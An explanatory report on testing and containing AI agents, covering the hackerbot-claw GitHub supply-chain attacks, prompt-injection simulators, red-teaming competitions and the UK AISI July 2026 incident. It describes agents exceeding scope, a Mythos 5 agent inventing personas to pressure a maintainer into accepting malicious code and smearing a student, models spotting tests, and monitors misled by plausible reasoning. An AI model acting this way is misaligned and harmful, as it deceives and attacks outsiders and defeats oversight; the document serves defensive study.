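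Only one of the known attacks targeted an AI agent. In that attack, the attacking account rewrote a project's instruction file to try to get an AI code reviewer to obey it. The reviewer, which ran on Claude, refused twice and posted warnings. One of those reviews took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

The account also benefited from trying repeatedly. It attacked awesome-go, a popular list of programming resources, six times in 18 hours, and only the last two attempts succeeded. The final one sent an access token to an outside server, and anyone with that token could have changed the project.

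Published accounts disagree about the scale of the campaign. Cohen (2026), BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* (2026) and Hirschberg's *When Your Friend's House Burns Down Twice* (2026) all differ from Sharma on at least one count. The last column covers Trivy, a widely used program that scans software for security flaws.

| Source | Projects targeted | Projects where code ran | Trivy releases deleted |
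|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma | At least 7 | 4, 5 or 6 in different passages | All from version 0.27.0 to 0.69.1 |
| Cohen | 6 | 3 confirmed | 97 |
| BoostSecurity | 8 | No total | No total |
| Hirschberg | 7 | 5 | 178 |

Much of the disagreement about where code ran comes from different standards of proof. Sharma's details support three confirmed cases, which match Cohen's. Sharma infers from signs such as long delays in normally instant steps that code also ran at two other projects, belonging to Microsoft and DataDog. A sixth case was a partial success in which a command started but then failed. Cohen's total of six targets probably leaves out a project that the account attacked on March 2, after the period that Cohen covers. The figures of 97 and 178 deleted releases are harder to reconcile, and the deletion removed the easiest way to check them.

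Nobody has publicly established who ran the account or how much of the work it did without human help. Cohen calls it "autonomous or semi-autonomous". The account claimed to be doing research, but it had no permission from the projects it attacked, and it could have proved the flaw at awesome-go without taking a token.

Trivy suffered the worst damage. On March 1, someone deleted years of its releases, renamed its repository and put an empty one in its place. Robert (2026), in *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot*, describes discovering the deletion when an ordinary installation failed at home. Someone had also used the stolen access to publish two fake versions of Trivy's extension for a code editor. These started up to five AI coding agents on a developer's machine, with instructions to collect passwords and other sensitive data.

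Sharma blamed hackerbot-claw for stealing the token that made this possible. But the maintainers' log, which Robert reproduces, records unauthorized use of the token from 12:01 UTC on February 27, about 15 hours before hackerbot-claw submitted its change to Trivy. BoostSecurity traces the probable theft to another account, MegaGame10418, which attacked Trivy soon after midnight that day. A month earlier, that account had tried a similar attack on a New Relic test repository. BoostSecurity suspects the repository was a security training exercise that the attacker used for practice.

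Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, found that hackerbot-claw behaved differently from the other intruder. Trivy's maintainers had initially thought one person probably controlled both accounts because of technical similarities. In *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, Rami McCarthy (2026) quotes Aqua's finding and rates the claim that hackerbot-claw compromised Trivy as false.

Still, hackerbot-claw also seems to have obtained the token. Its code ran in Trivy's automation on February 28, and 19 minutes later someone used the token to deface the project's front page with a message in hackerbot-claw's name. The writer claimed to have revoked the token to protect Trivy. Nobody has verified this, and it is doubtful because Robert attributes the March 1 deletions to the same token.

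A second attack came on March 19. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the Trivy team had replaced its credentials on March 1 but missed some, and the attackers used those to return. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026) had suggested the team never replaced the stolen token, while another version of the article says the attackers' route back was still under investigation. Aqua Security's account is probably the best available because it draws on the company's own investigation.

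The attackers published a version of Trivy that stole passwords and keys, and they redirected nearly every version of a companion tool to malicious code. More than 10,000 automated workflows on GitHub refer to that tool. Homebrew, a service that installs software, then spread the malicious version of Trivy further. BoostSecurity found that Homebrew's automation built it, put it through basic tests and released it without human review. Hirschberg reports that the attackers used credentials stolen this way to spread a self-copying program through 47 packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software.

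The credential-stealing code contained the name of TeamPCP, a known criminal group. Aqua Security considers the label plausible but says it could be false. StepSecurity (2026), the firm that published Sharma's analysis, treats the February and March attacks as the work of one attacker. But OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) says that nobody has confirmed whether TeamPCP ran hackerbot-claw or used access that someone else had gained.

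The harm we can attribute to hackerbot-claw with some confidence is therefore smaller than early reports suggested. The agent ran code in strangers' projects and took at least one token. The March attack stemmed from the February break-in at Trivy, but another account probably committed the original theft, and there is no good evidence that the March attackers needed hackerbot-claw's work. The agent's message on Trivy's front page was arguably a warning, because it announced the token leak about 20 hours before the releases disappeared.

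## What a test copy can and cannot show

A tester can ask a test copy of the support agent for a refund a thousand times without costing anyone money. The retailer then has to decide how far the result applies to the agent its customers use.

### Fidelity

Fidelity is how well a copy's behavior predicts the live system's. An attack that works on the copy but would fail on the live system is a false alarm, and an engineer may waste a few days on it. A false clearance, where an attack fails on the copy but would work on the live system, is usually worse because the flaw stays in place and the retailer believes the system is safe.

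Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, express this as two probabilities, for tests that end in a pass or a fail:

verdict fidelity = P(the copy and the live system give the same result)

false clearance risk = P(the live system fails, given that the copy passed)

Researchers compared a smart-home simulator with real lamps monitored by a camera. The simulator marked all 240 light trials as passed, but the camera caught 42 failures that lasted less than a second. In five trials from a pilot, an agent switched a lamp off and checked it a tenth of a second later. The simulator marked all five as passed, but the real lamp was still on at each check. It went off soon afterwards, so the simulator was right about the lamp's final state but wrong about its state when the agent checked.

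A copy can therefore have high fidelity for one question and low fidelity for another. The retailer's copy may be very good at predicting what the agent writes but bad at predicting whether a refund goes through. A second copy may not help. Zhan and colleagues tried a second simulator, but it never disagreed with the first on cases both covered, so it caught none of the first one's mistakes.

In *GitInject* (2026), Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues measured how well simulators predict the results of real prompt injection attacks. They tried 69 possible attack routes against AI coding agents on GitHub itself, where 14 succeeded and 55 failed. They then checked what three published simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, would have predicted.

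| Simulator | Working attacks it caught (of 14) | False alarms (of 55) | Agreement with GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 8 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |

The two simulators with the highest agreement predicted that every attack would fail, and they scored well because most did. The false clearance risk, which is the share of cleared routes that worked on GitHub, is more informative than agreement. AgentDojo cleared 57 routes, of which 10 worked, a risk of 17.5%. The other two cleared all 69, of which 14 worked, a risk of 20.3%, which is the same as declaring every attack harmless without running a test.

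The simulators did badly because they lacked the credentials present on GitHub's machines and the restrictions those machines enforce. Isbarov and colleagues acknowledge that the simulators were not designed for this setting, and the 69 routes were deliberately chosen to include some that depend on such details. The percentages don't apply to other systems, but they show that a clean result in a simulator can be weak evidence that the real system is safe.

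A deployer can roughly estimate how closely its copy matches the live system by running the same harmless probes on both. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) recommends such comparisons and warns against treating success in a simulation as proof about deployment. If the nonsense word appeared in seven of ten live replies but only one of ten replies from the copy, the retailer should distrust the copy. A close match would suggest that the copy replies as the live agent does, but not that it handles refunds the same way.

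### What copies usually lack

| Missing from the copy | What the copy often has instead | What a test of the retailer's agent could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | A few dozen invented orders | Two customers share an email address, and the agent shows each the other's orders |
| Real permissions | A login made for testing | The live login can also edit orders |
| Third-party services | A stand-in that accepts every request | The payment company blocks the tenth refund in an hour |
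| Accumulated memory | An empty file of notes | An old note tells the agent to trust a certain sender |
| The current model | The version in use when someone built the copy | The model behaves differently after an update |
| Human responders | Nobody | Staff take two days to notice an attack |

Copies also go out of date, so one that predicted well at first may predict badly a few months later. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in ChatGPT. The typical variation in these rates while one model was in service was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain part of this.

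The same researchers at OpenAI tried to make tests more realistic by replaying real use. They removed identifying information from real conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations in total. Their forecasts of how often each kind of misbehavior would occur correlated strongly with the actual rates after release (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale).

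The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 involved the model using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between their replay setup and the live system. If the two had matched perfectly, their largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Replay also misses rare events. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

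A model may also be able to tell that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues had a separate model sort transcripts into tests and real use, the model recognized at least 98.9% of conventional tests in every category and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. A good result is harder to trust if the model can recognize the test, though recognizing it doesn't prove that the model behaves differently.

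### Steps between a copy and the live system

Qi and colleagues recommend a series of steps in which the agent gradually gains freedom and the stakes rise.

**Simulated tools.** A script or a second model invents the answer to each tool call, so no call has a real effect. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a simulation run by a language model can't reproduce every outside effect. Williams and colleagues write that for long agent sessions, rebuilding everything the agent might touch can be infeasible, but letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

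Researchers made the simulation more realistic by giving the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool results and read-only access to network services. Another model, shown a real and a simulated session, then mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without those aids, it did so 11.6% of the time. Some of the realism therefore came from letting the simulation read from live services.

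**Dummy accounts.** The agent uses real services, but the tester owns every account it can reach. Isbarov and colleagues created a new GitHub repository for each run and deleted it afterwards. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) gave an OpenClaw agent test accounts on Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small real balance. Their 169 attacks succeeded between 10.7% and 29.6% of the time, depending on the model. A simulator can record that an agent tried to send an email but may not show whether the email would have arrived. The main limitation of dummy accounts is that the agent has no history with real customers.

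In **shadow mode**, the agent receives real inputs, but the harness blocks and logs its actions. At the retailer, a second agent would read the same customer email as the first, but only the first could reply or pay. The tester can email a request for money and check the log to see whether the shadow agent tried to issue a refund, which nearly answers the question that the nonsense-word probe left open.

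Shadow mode won't show whether the payment program would have paid. The test also becomes less reliable after the first blocked action, because the agent's next step depends on a made-up answer. Shadow mode doesn't protect privacy either. If an injection makes the shadow agent fetch a stranger's order, the order still ends up in a log that the tester may read.

Shadow mode does catch practical problems. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for smaller companies, mentions missing data, fragile connections between programs, and mistakes that employees have been quietly correcting. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a program that checks a live agent's output for signs of fabrication. On its first day in shadow mode, the program raised a false alarm about star ratings, which repeat for good reason. Outside shadow mode, that alarm would have come back every day. The developers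 fixed the problem the same day, and the program raised no alarms for the next 26 days. This shows that the fix worked, but not that the program would catch a real failure.

In a **limited release**, the agent acts for a small share of real users, and engineers can quickly switch back to the old version. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places this stage after shadow mode and advises full release only once the operator has tested its monitoring and its means of switching back. An attack at this stage is a live test that puts fewer people at risk than one after full release, but it can harm each of them just as much.

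### 1.8 million attacks on simulated agents

Testers can attack a copy on a scale that nobody could justify on a live system. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make agents break their rules, competing for $171,800 in prizes. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 invented scenarios with simulated tools. In one, a medical clerk agent had access to 100 patients' records, and the attacker had to obtain someone else's. If each attempt had carried even a 0.2% chance of affecting a real outsider, the competition would have affected outsiders about 3,600 times.

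More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded. The paper's main figure, 12.7%, is higher because it is measured per user session, and one session can contain many attempts. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. Every model broke its rules in every type of scenario at least a few times.

Those models are now old. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a follow-up competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Of those attempts, 8,648 succeeded, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. An attack counted only if the agent both took the harmful action and met conditions about concealing it, so the lower rates don't prove that agents had become safer.

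The competitions are good evidence that models will make forbidden tool calls, and they show which kinds of attack work. They are much weaker evidence of how much risk any one company faces. The medical clerk had instructions to look up only the current patient, but a real clinic's database might enforce that rule itself, just as the retailer's payment program enforces the $200 cap. The simulated result would overstate the risk at such a clinic and understate it at one whose agent could also change prescriptions.

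### Why a pass is hard to interpret

Government bodies from eight countries and the European Commission ran a joint exercise mainly to learn how to test agents, and reported openly what went wrong. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, run in nine languages with entirely synthetic tools. One agent behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average, and the other in about 23%.

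Some tools were unrealistic. A stand-in for GitHub's search didn't accept the site's usual search terms, so searches that used them failed. Agents failed to carry out about 30% of harmless tasks in English. Because an agent that can't use a tool can't do much harm with it, these failures made it hard to tell how safely a more capable agent would have acted.

The agents also sometimes noticed that they were in a simulation, and Seah and colleagues counted at least seven such cases in English. In one task, an agent created a fake identity for an official application and added a warning about using such simulations responsibly. A copy may therefore make an agent look more dangerous than it is, if the agent would have refused in a setting it believed was real. An agent may also behave well because it has recognized a test, and so look safer than it is.

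The scores are imprecise too. There were 156 tasks for each model and language, so a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks. Each task also ran only once, and results can vary between runs. In a separate part of the exercise, on hacking skills, agents tried each task in one set ten times, and about half of the tasks produced a mixture of successes and failures. Isbarov and colleagues calculate that even five failures in five runs are consistent with a true success rate as high as 43%.

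AI judges are another source of error. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient. When an attack has a concrete effect, it is safer to check whether the record changed or the email went out, as Zhao and colleagues did.

### What live testing found on a university network

The best evidence here of what live testing can find comes from a study that compared the ARTEMIS agent with ten professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. Seven of the network's 12 sections were open to the internet. Each professional received $2,000 and had up to ten hours of active work. Together they found 49 confirmed flaws, and each found at least one critical flaw that gave control of a system. Most of the professionals found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws were each found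 by only one or two people.

The study also shows that practice exercises can be a poor predictor of live performance. Lin and colleagues ran the same model, GPT-5, inside ARTEMIS and inside an older framework called CyAgent. On a standard set of hacking puzzles, the two scored 48.6% and 45.9%, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. On the live network, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 points and beat five of the ten professionals, while CyAgent scored 19.4 and lost to all ten.

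ARTEMIS also broke into an outdated server that the human testers had given up on because their browsers refused to load its page. Someone building a copy of the network could easily have left that server out.

The safeguards were strict. University IT staff had trained the people who watched the agents, and an agent could be stopped in three separate ways: by ending its process, shutting down its machine or cutting its network connection. The rules forbade attempts to trick staff, and the university fixed every flaw before Lin and colleagues published.

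The IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so even this live test didn't measure how people would respond to a real attack. The researchers also had no copy of the network to compare it with, so nobody can say how many of the flaws a good copy would have revealed. They plan to build some copies.

### The argument for live testing

The argument for attacking a live agent is that some flaws exist only in the live system, attackers will look for them, and a controlled test does less harm than waiting for an attack. Regulators require some banks to undergo live tests for similar reasons.

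The first premise is true, but it covers fewer flaws than it seems to. The simulators missed most of the attacks that worked on GitHub, but Isbarov and colleagues found those attacks using throwaway repositories, without touching a stranger's project. Engineers can find other flaws by reading the live system's settings. The remaining flaws depend on accumulated memory, unusual data or human mistakes. For example, Cline deleted the wrong token and left the stolen one working. No copy of its software would have revealed the error, but engineers could have found it with a very mild live check, by trying the stolen token to see whether the system still accepted it.

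Some evidence supports the second premise. Someone attacked Cline's repository 38 days after the company added its agent, and hackerbot-claw searched for projects with badly configured automation. But these were public projects whose settings anyone could read, unlike a retailer's. Flawed agents that nobody attacks also don't make the news. Attackers will almost certainly write to an open support inbox, but they are much less certain to find a flaw that the retailer's own testers could not find on a copy.

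The third premise is the weakest because it leaves out other options. Instead of waiting, the retailer could improve its copy, lower the refund cap or have a person approve each refund. Tighter limits also protect against flaws that no test finds. It makes sense to find as many failures as possible in the copy first, since *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) puts the cost of fixing a failure found in staging orders of magnitude below that of one found in production. A live test is worth running only if it adds enough to these measures to justify its risk.

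### A worked example

Suppose a company has finished testing its copy. It thinks there is a 10% chance that its live agent has a flaw that only live testing can reveal. If the flaw exists, there is a 20% chance that criminals will exploit it, at a cost of $5 million. The expected loss is:

0.10 × 0.20 × $5,000,000 = $100,000

A live test that finds the flaw half the time is therefore worth $50,000, provided the company fixes the flaw before anyone exploits it. The test could also go wrong and cause $2 million of damage.

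| Chance that the test causes the damage | Expected damage | Net value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| 2.5% | $50,000 | $0 |
| 5% | $100,000 | −$50,000 |

These figures leave out the tester's fee and the cost of the fix. They also give equal weight to the company's losses and a bystander's, although only the company chose to run the test. If further work with dummy accounts halved the chance of an undiscovered flaw, the live test would be worth only $25,000, and a 1.25% chance of damage would cancel its value.

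Most of the inputs are guesses. Nobody has measured how often deployed agents have flaws that appear only live, or how often criminals exploit them. The two damage figures depend on the company. The little evidence about the chance of finding a flaw isn't encouraging. On the university network, one tester would have found a typical flaw perhaps 15% of the time, which would cut the value of the test to $15,000. But a tester who examines one agent closely should do better than one who has ten hours for 8,000 machines.

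The chance of damage matters most, and nobody has measured that either. The university study involved about 38 sessions, counting people, agents and some follow-up trials. None caused a known problem, but that is consistent with a damage rate of up to about 8% per session, well above the 2.5% at which the example breaks even.

In a test of 50 attempts, staying below 2.5% means that fewer than about one attempt in 2,000 can cause the damage. To be 95% confident of that, the company would need about 6,000 attempts in a row without harm. It could run them on its copy, but a copy without real customers or outside services can't show how often a probe would reach them.

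## Keeping tests contained

A test copy of the support agent can email real customers if an engineer leaves it connected to the retailer's mail server. Containment means keeping a test's effects within its scope, which is separate from how closely the copy resembles the live system. Even a very faithful copy can have effects outside the test. A fully contained copy can also omit so much of the live system that an attack fails only because it has nothing to target.

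In 2026, several test environments let AI models reach real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July, describes how Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during hacking tests. Anthropic found a fourth case in August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the same outside partner had built all four tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected. On July 29, CyberScoop reported a similar mistake in a test of OpenAI's models involving the firm Irregular. The models reached a real website and exploited it, apparently treating it as part of the exercise.

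More realistic copies would have leaked just as badly. An engineer might have caught the mistake beforehand with a routine check, by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment and seeing whether there was any response.

### What a sandbox isolates

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent's tool calls run. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes the software that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built for this purpose. The harness, which is the program that controls the test, stays outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, so code that the agent writes runs separately from the harness.

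The institute distinguishes three kinds of isolation. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model can use and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps the agent from taking over the computer that the sandbox runs on, and network isolation controls which outside systems it can contact. A sandbox can be strict in one respect and loose in another. The retailer's support agent can't run code, so host isolation hardly matters for it, but it could do damage through its connections to email and payments.

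### The controls and what they limit

Suppose a tester wants to send a support agent 50 emails, each asking for a one-cent refund. They use a copy of the agent but connect it to the real payment program, because a stand-in might accept requests that the real one would reject.

| Control | Harm it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound network rules | Contact with systems outside the scope | Misuse of a system on the permitted list |
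| Fake recipients | Messages to strangers | Real addresses that the agent finds elsewhere |
| Spending limits | Refunds and bills for model use | Damage that costs nothing to do |
| Short-lived credentials | Use of a stolen login after the test | Misuse before the login expires |
| Real-time monitoring | Further bad actions after the first | Bad actions that look normal |
| Tested shutdown | A fault that keeps running | Messages already sent |
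| Logs | Harm that nobody notices | The harm itself |
| Cleanup | Effects that outlast the test | Copies in other people's hands |

Outbound network rules list the addresses a test may contact and block all others. They give the most protection, because an agent can't harm a system it can't reach. Here the list could contain the payment company and one mail server. To make the mail server safer, the tester fills the order database with invented customers whose email addresses all belong to the tester, so a reply sent to the wrong customer still reaches the tester. The mail server should also reject mail to any other address, in case the agent finds a real one in an old note.

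At the usual cap of $200 each, 50 refunds could cost $10,000. If the payment program allows the test account only $1 in total, the retailer can lose no more than that, and the $1 still covers all 50 attempts. The test's model use also needs a limit, with a budget separate from the live agent's, so that a runaway test doesn't stop the service for customers.

A credential is a password, key or token that lets a program into a system. The intruder who published the false version of Cline could not have done so with a token that expired after a day.

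Monitoring is most dependable when it checks actions against a simple rule. For example, a program can block any refund to an account outside the test, whatever the agent's reason for attempting it. A person can also approve actions one at a time. The five countries' guidance on agents, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, recommends this where mistakes would do serious harm, such as before a system reset or the deletion of critical records. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved about 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic also says that people give each request less attention as they see more of them. The retailer's engineer will probably be more alert if the harness shows them only the unusual refunds.

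Shutting down an agent involves more than stopping the model. Queued emails may still go out, and a scheduled task may restart the agent. An engineer should first try the shutdown on a harmless run and time it.

Testers should keep logs where the agent can't edit them. The value of logs is clearest when a test goes wrong unnoticed, as in Anthropic's fourth case, from January. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed it. The company later searched about 481 million. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of these for closer review, and Anthropic found no further case as serious. It could then notify everyone affected, which would have been impossible without the transcripts.

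### The UK institute's July 2026 incident

In late July 2026, AISI compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must solve a hacking challenge such as finding protected data. It ran seven models 122 times in total. Virtual machines, which are simulated computers, separated the agents from the institute's other systems. But AISI deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse for hacking.

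In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions toward real people and organizations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to deceive people without being instructed to. It submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

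The percentages don't reliably show how often a fresh run would go wrong, because the runs affected each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. CyberScoop reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused access tokens that another agent had left on GitHub. If AISI had cleaned up after each run, some of the later actions might not have happened.

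The institute found no real-world harm, although it says some actions had a limited real-world effect. But the test probably left two outsiders slightly worse off. The maintainer had to deal with invented people. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the agent also used another fake account to try to discredit Sinan Can Demir, a student who had warned the maintainer about the code.

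The agents used an internet connection that AISI had given them, so stronger host isolation would not have prevented the incident. AISI stresses that this was not a sandbox escape, and none of the agents tried to break out or attack the institute's own systems. OpenAI's models, by contrast, did break out of an isolated environment before they reached Hugging Face. AISI already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, but not in the one where the incident occurred.

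### Why it happened, and what limited the damage

AISI named several causes. The agents were persistent, the challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the task instructions made the challenge look unsolvable within the scope. That mistake can't be the full explanation, because agents also exceeded the scope in some runs where they had everything they needed.

The other causes were the institute's own decisions. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to track the evaluation as it ran. It also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or acting against outsiders online, because models trained to behave well hadn't clearly needed such instructions. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* adds that the institute's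 technical report lists the disabled safeguards among five possible factors.

AISI did not rerun the evaluation changing one factor at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. But only the internet connection was necessary for the 19 actions to reach anyone.

People who were not part of the test deserve much of the credit for limiting the damage. The maintainer refused the malicious code. A member of the public, apparently Demir, suspected it and opened it only inside an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier behind it.

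The institute's own response was quick once it began, but a three-day delay before the alert limited its use. The unsanctioned activity began on July 25, and the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of July 28. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. Later that day, according to Out-Law, AISI disabled access to the models for all users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre.

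AISI then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had contacted. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technology officer, as warning that detecting an incident afterwards is not enough.

### The pause and the October changes

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On October 1, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that AISI could resume most of its evaluations. With support from the National Cyber Security Centre, AISI had made the three changes it promised in August, but it said that more work remained.

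AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It also introduced real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the scope, and redesigned its evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions. The redesign includes checking that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route.

The changes match the causes well. Checking that tasks are possible takes little effort but is easy to overlook, because people usually think an impossible task only wastes time. Here, impossible tasks may have led agents to contact strangers. The monitoring will help more if it blocks actions instead of only reporting them. An alert one minute after an email is sent is much better than one three days later, but it still comes too late to stop the email.

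Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes both the company's own incidents and AISI's partly to a failure of operational security. Anthropic improved its containment and monitoring and developed practices for outside evaluators. *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) lists hardened sandboxes and real-time monitoring among the changes. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI said it would review outside evaluators' requests for internet access and the conditions under which a test must stop.

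### What an evaluation can teach someone testing a live agent

AISI was evaluating models rather than a deployed service. It had given the agents a hacking task and removed filters that ordinary customers can't remove. The 8% figure therefore gives almost no indication of how often the retailer's support agent would contact strangers during a test.

Containment matters more on the tester's side. Many testers now use an AI agent to run the probes, and like the agents in AISI's evaluation, it has a difficult goal, a set of tools and some connection to the outside. Suppose the retailer's tester tells an attacking agent to get a refund it isn't entitled to. If the support agent keeps refusing, the attacking agent might write to a real employee or try the payment company's systems instead. Either could achieve the goal, but both are outside the test's scope.

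This need not happen: ARTEMIS stayed within its scope on the university network, though under constant supervision.

### Can instructions or model safeguards replace technical limits?

AISI's agents had no instruction to leave outsiders alone, so an obvious remedy is to add one. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They restarted Mythos 5 from the point just before it submitted the malicious code and gave it a summary of its earlier work. A simulator without internet access generated a fake result for every tool call, so nothing the model did could affect anyone outside the test.

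The researchers then added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even though, when asked directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers then added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

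The instruction evidently helped a great deal, since it cut the rate from 100% to 12%. A standing instruction at the start of the task might do better, because that is where a model normally finds its limits, as Järviniemi and colleagues point out. The sample is also small, and three attacks in 25 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Even so, at 12%, ten runs that reached the same point would have a 72% chance of including at least one attack:

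1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.72

Mistaken instructions can increase the risk. In Anthropic's four incidents, the model was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, which gave it a reason to treat real systems as fake.

Another proposal is to rely on better-trained models. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often recognized that someone might be testing whether it acts as intended. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show what the model would do if it believed the situation was ordinary work.

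Another weakness of safeguards that read a model's reasoning is that bad reasoning can mislead them. A network rule that blocks connections avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the reasoning. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with bad arguments that the target was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding tool as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although plenty of human programmers keep such files. Anthropic's own analysis, which the study cites, found that its after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged the behavior, because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable.

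AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The evidence supports this, but technical limits can fail too, as the misconfigured environments showed. Instructions and trained restraint are therefore worth having as additional safeguards.

### Realism against isolation

The argument for loose containment is that a sealed test can miss important behavior. AISI gave its agents internet access partly so that they could download tools and partly because a human attacker would have it. In the toolkit announcement, AISI complained that some existing sandboxes were unsuitable for testing complex tasks because they let an agent run code but cut it off from the internet or files.

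Isolation also limited what the follow-up study could conclude, although it protected everyone. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra, one of the models they most wanted to compare, out of the main analysis because it too often identified its surroundings as simulated.

The follow-up study reproduced the attacks in simulation. It also included 100 invented scenarios, in which other models made similar attacks on outsiders. The behavior can therefore appear without any real outsiders. Still, the argument that only an open test would have revealed it has some force. AISI had never before seen an agent target real people with deception, and it saw this only because the agents could reach some. The researchers built their simulations after the incident had shown them what to look for, and an ordinary sealed range contains no strangers for an agent to mistreat.

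The remedy is to add simulated outsiders to the sandbox, such as a fake code-sharing site, fake maintainers and fake customers. This makes it both more realistic and better contained than a sandbox that is merely cut off from the internet. Building these simulations takes work, and a capable model may detect that they are fake. But much of what testers want from the internet is easier to supply. Engineers can copy the tools agents need into the sandbox, which is safer than letting agents visit the sites that offer them, because a connection that can download data can usually send it too.

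For the retailer, the choice depends on what the tester wants to learn. A sealed copy can show fairly well whether an email can make the agent request a refund. To learn whether the payment program would pay, the tester needs the real program, but not real customers or a $200 cap. To learn how the staff would respond to an attack, the tester needs the staff, whom no sandbox can contain. Testers should open a connection only when a particular question requires it, which is roughly the rule AISI adopted for internet access after July.

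### Australia's guidance, and which rules are binding

On November 12, 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance for organizations that test AI models and agents for hacking ability or for use in cyber defense. It focuses on higher-risk tests, in which an agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or the tester has weakened the model's safeguards. AISI's evaluation fit both descriptions.

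The directorate recommends starting with threat modeling, working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. Organizations should then limit permissions and use short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke. They should also test their emergency shutdown, make sure operators can isolate systems, and apply the lessons of earlier incidents. The directorate cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, which fits the evidence from Mythos 5.

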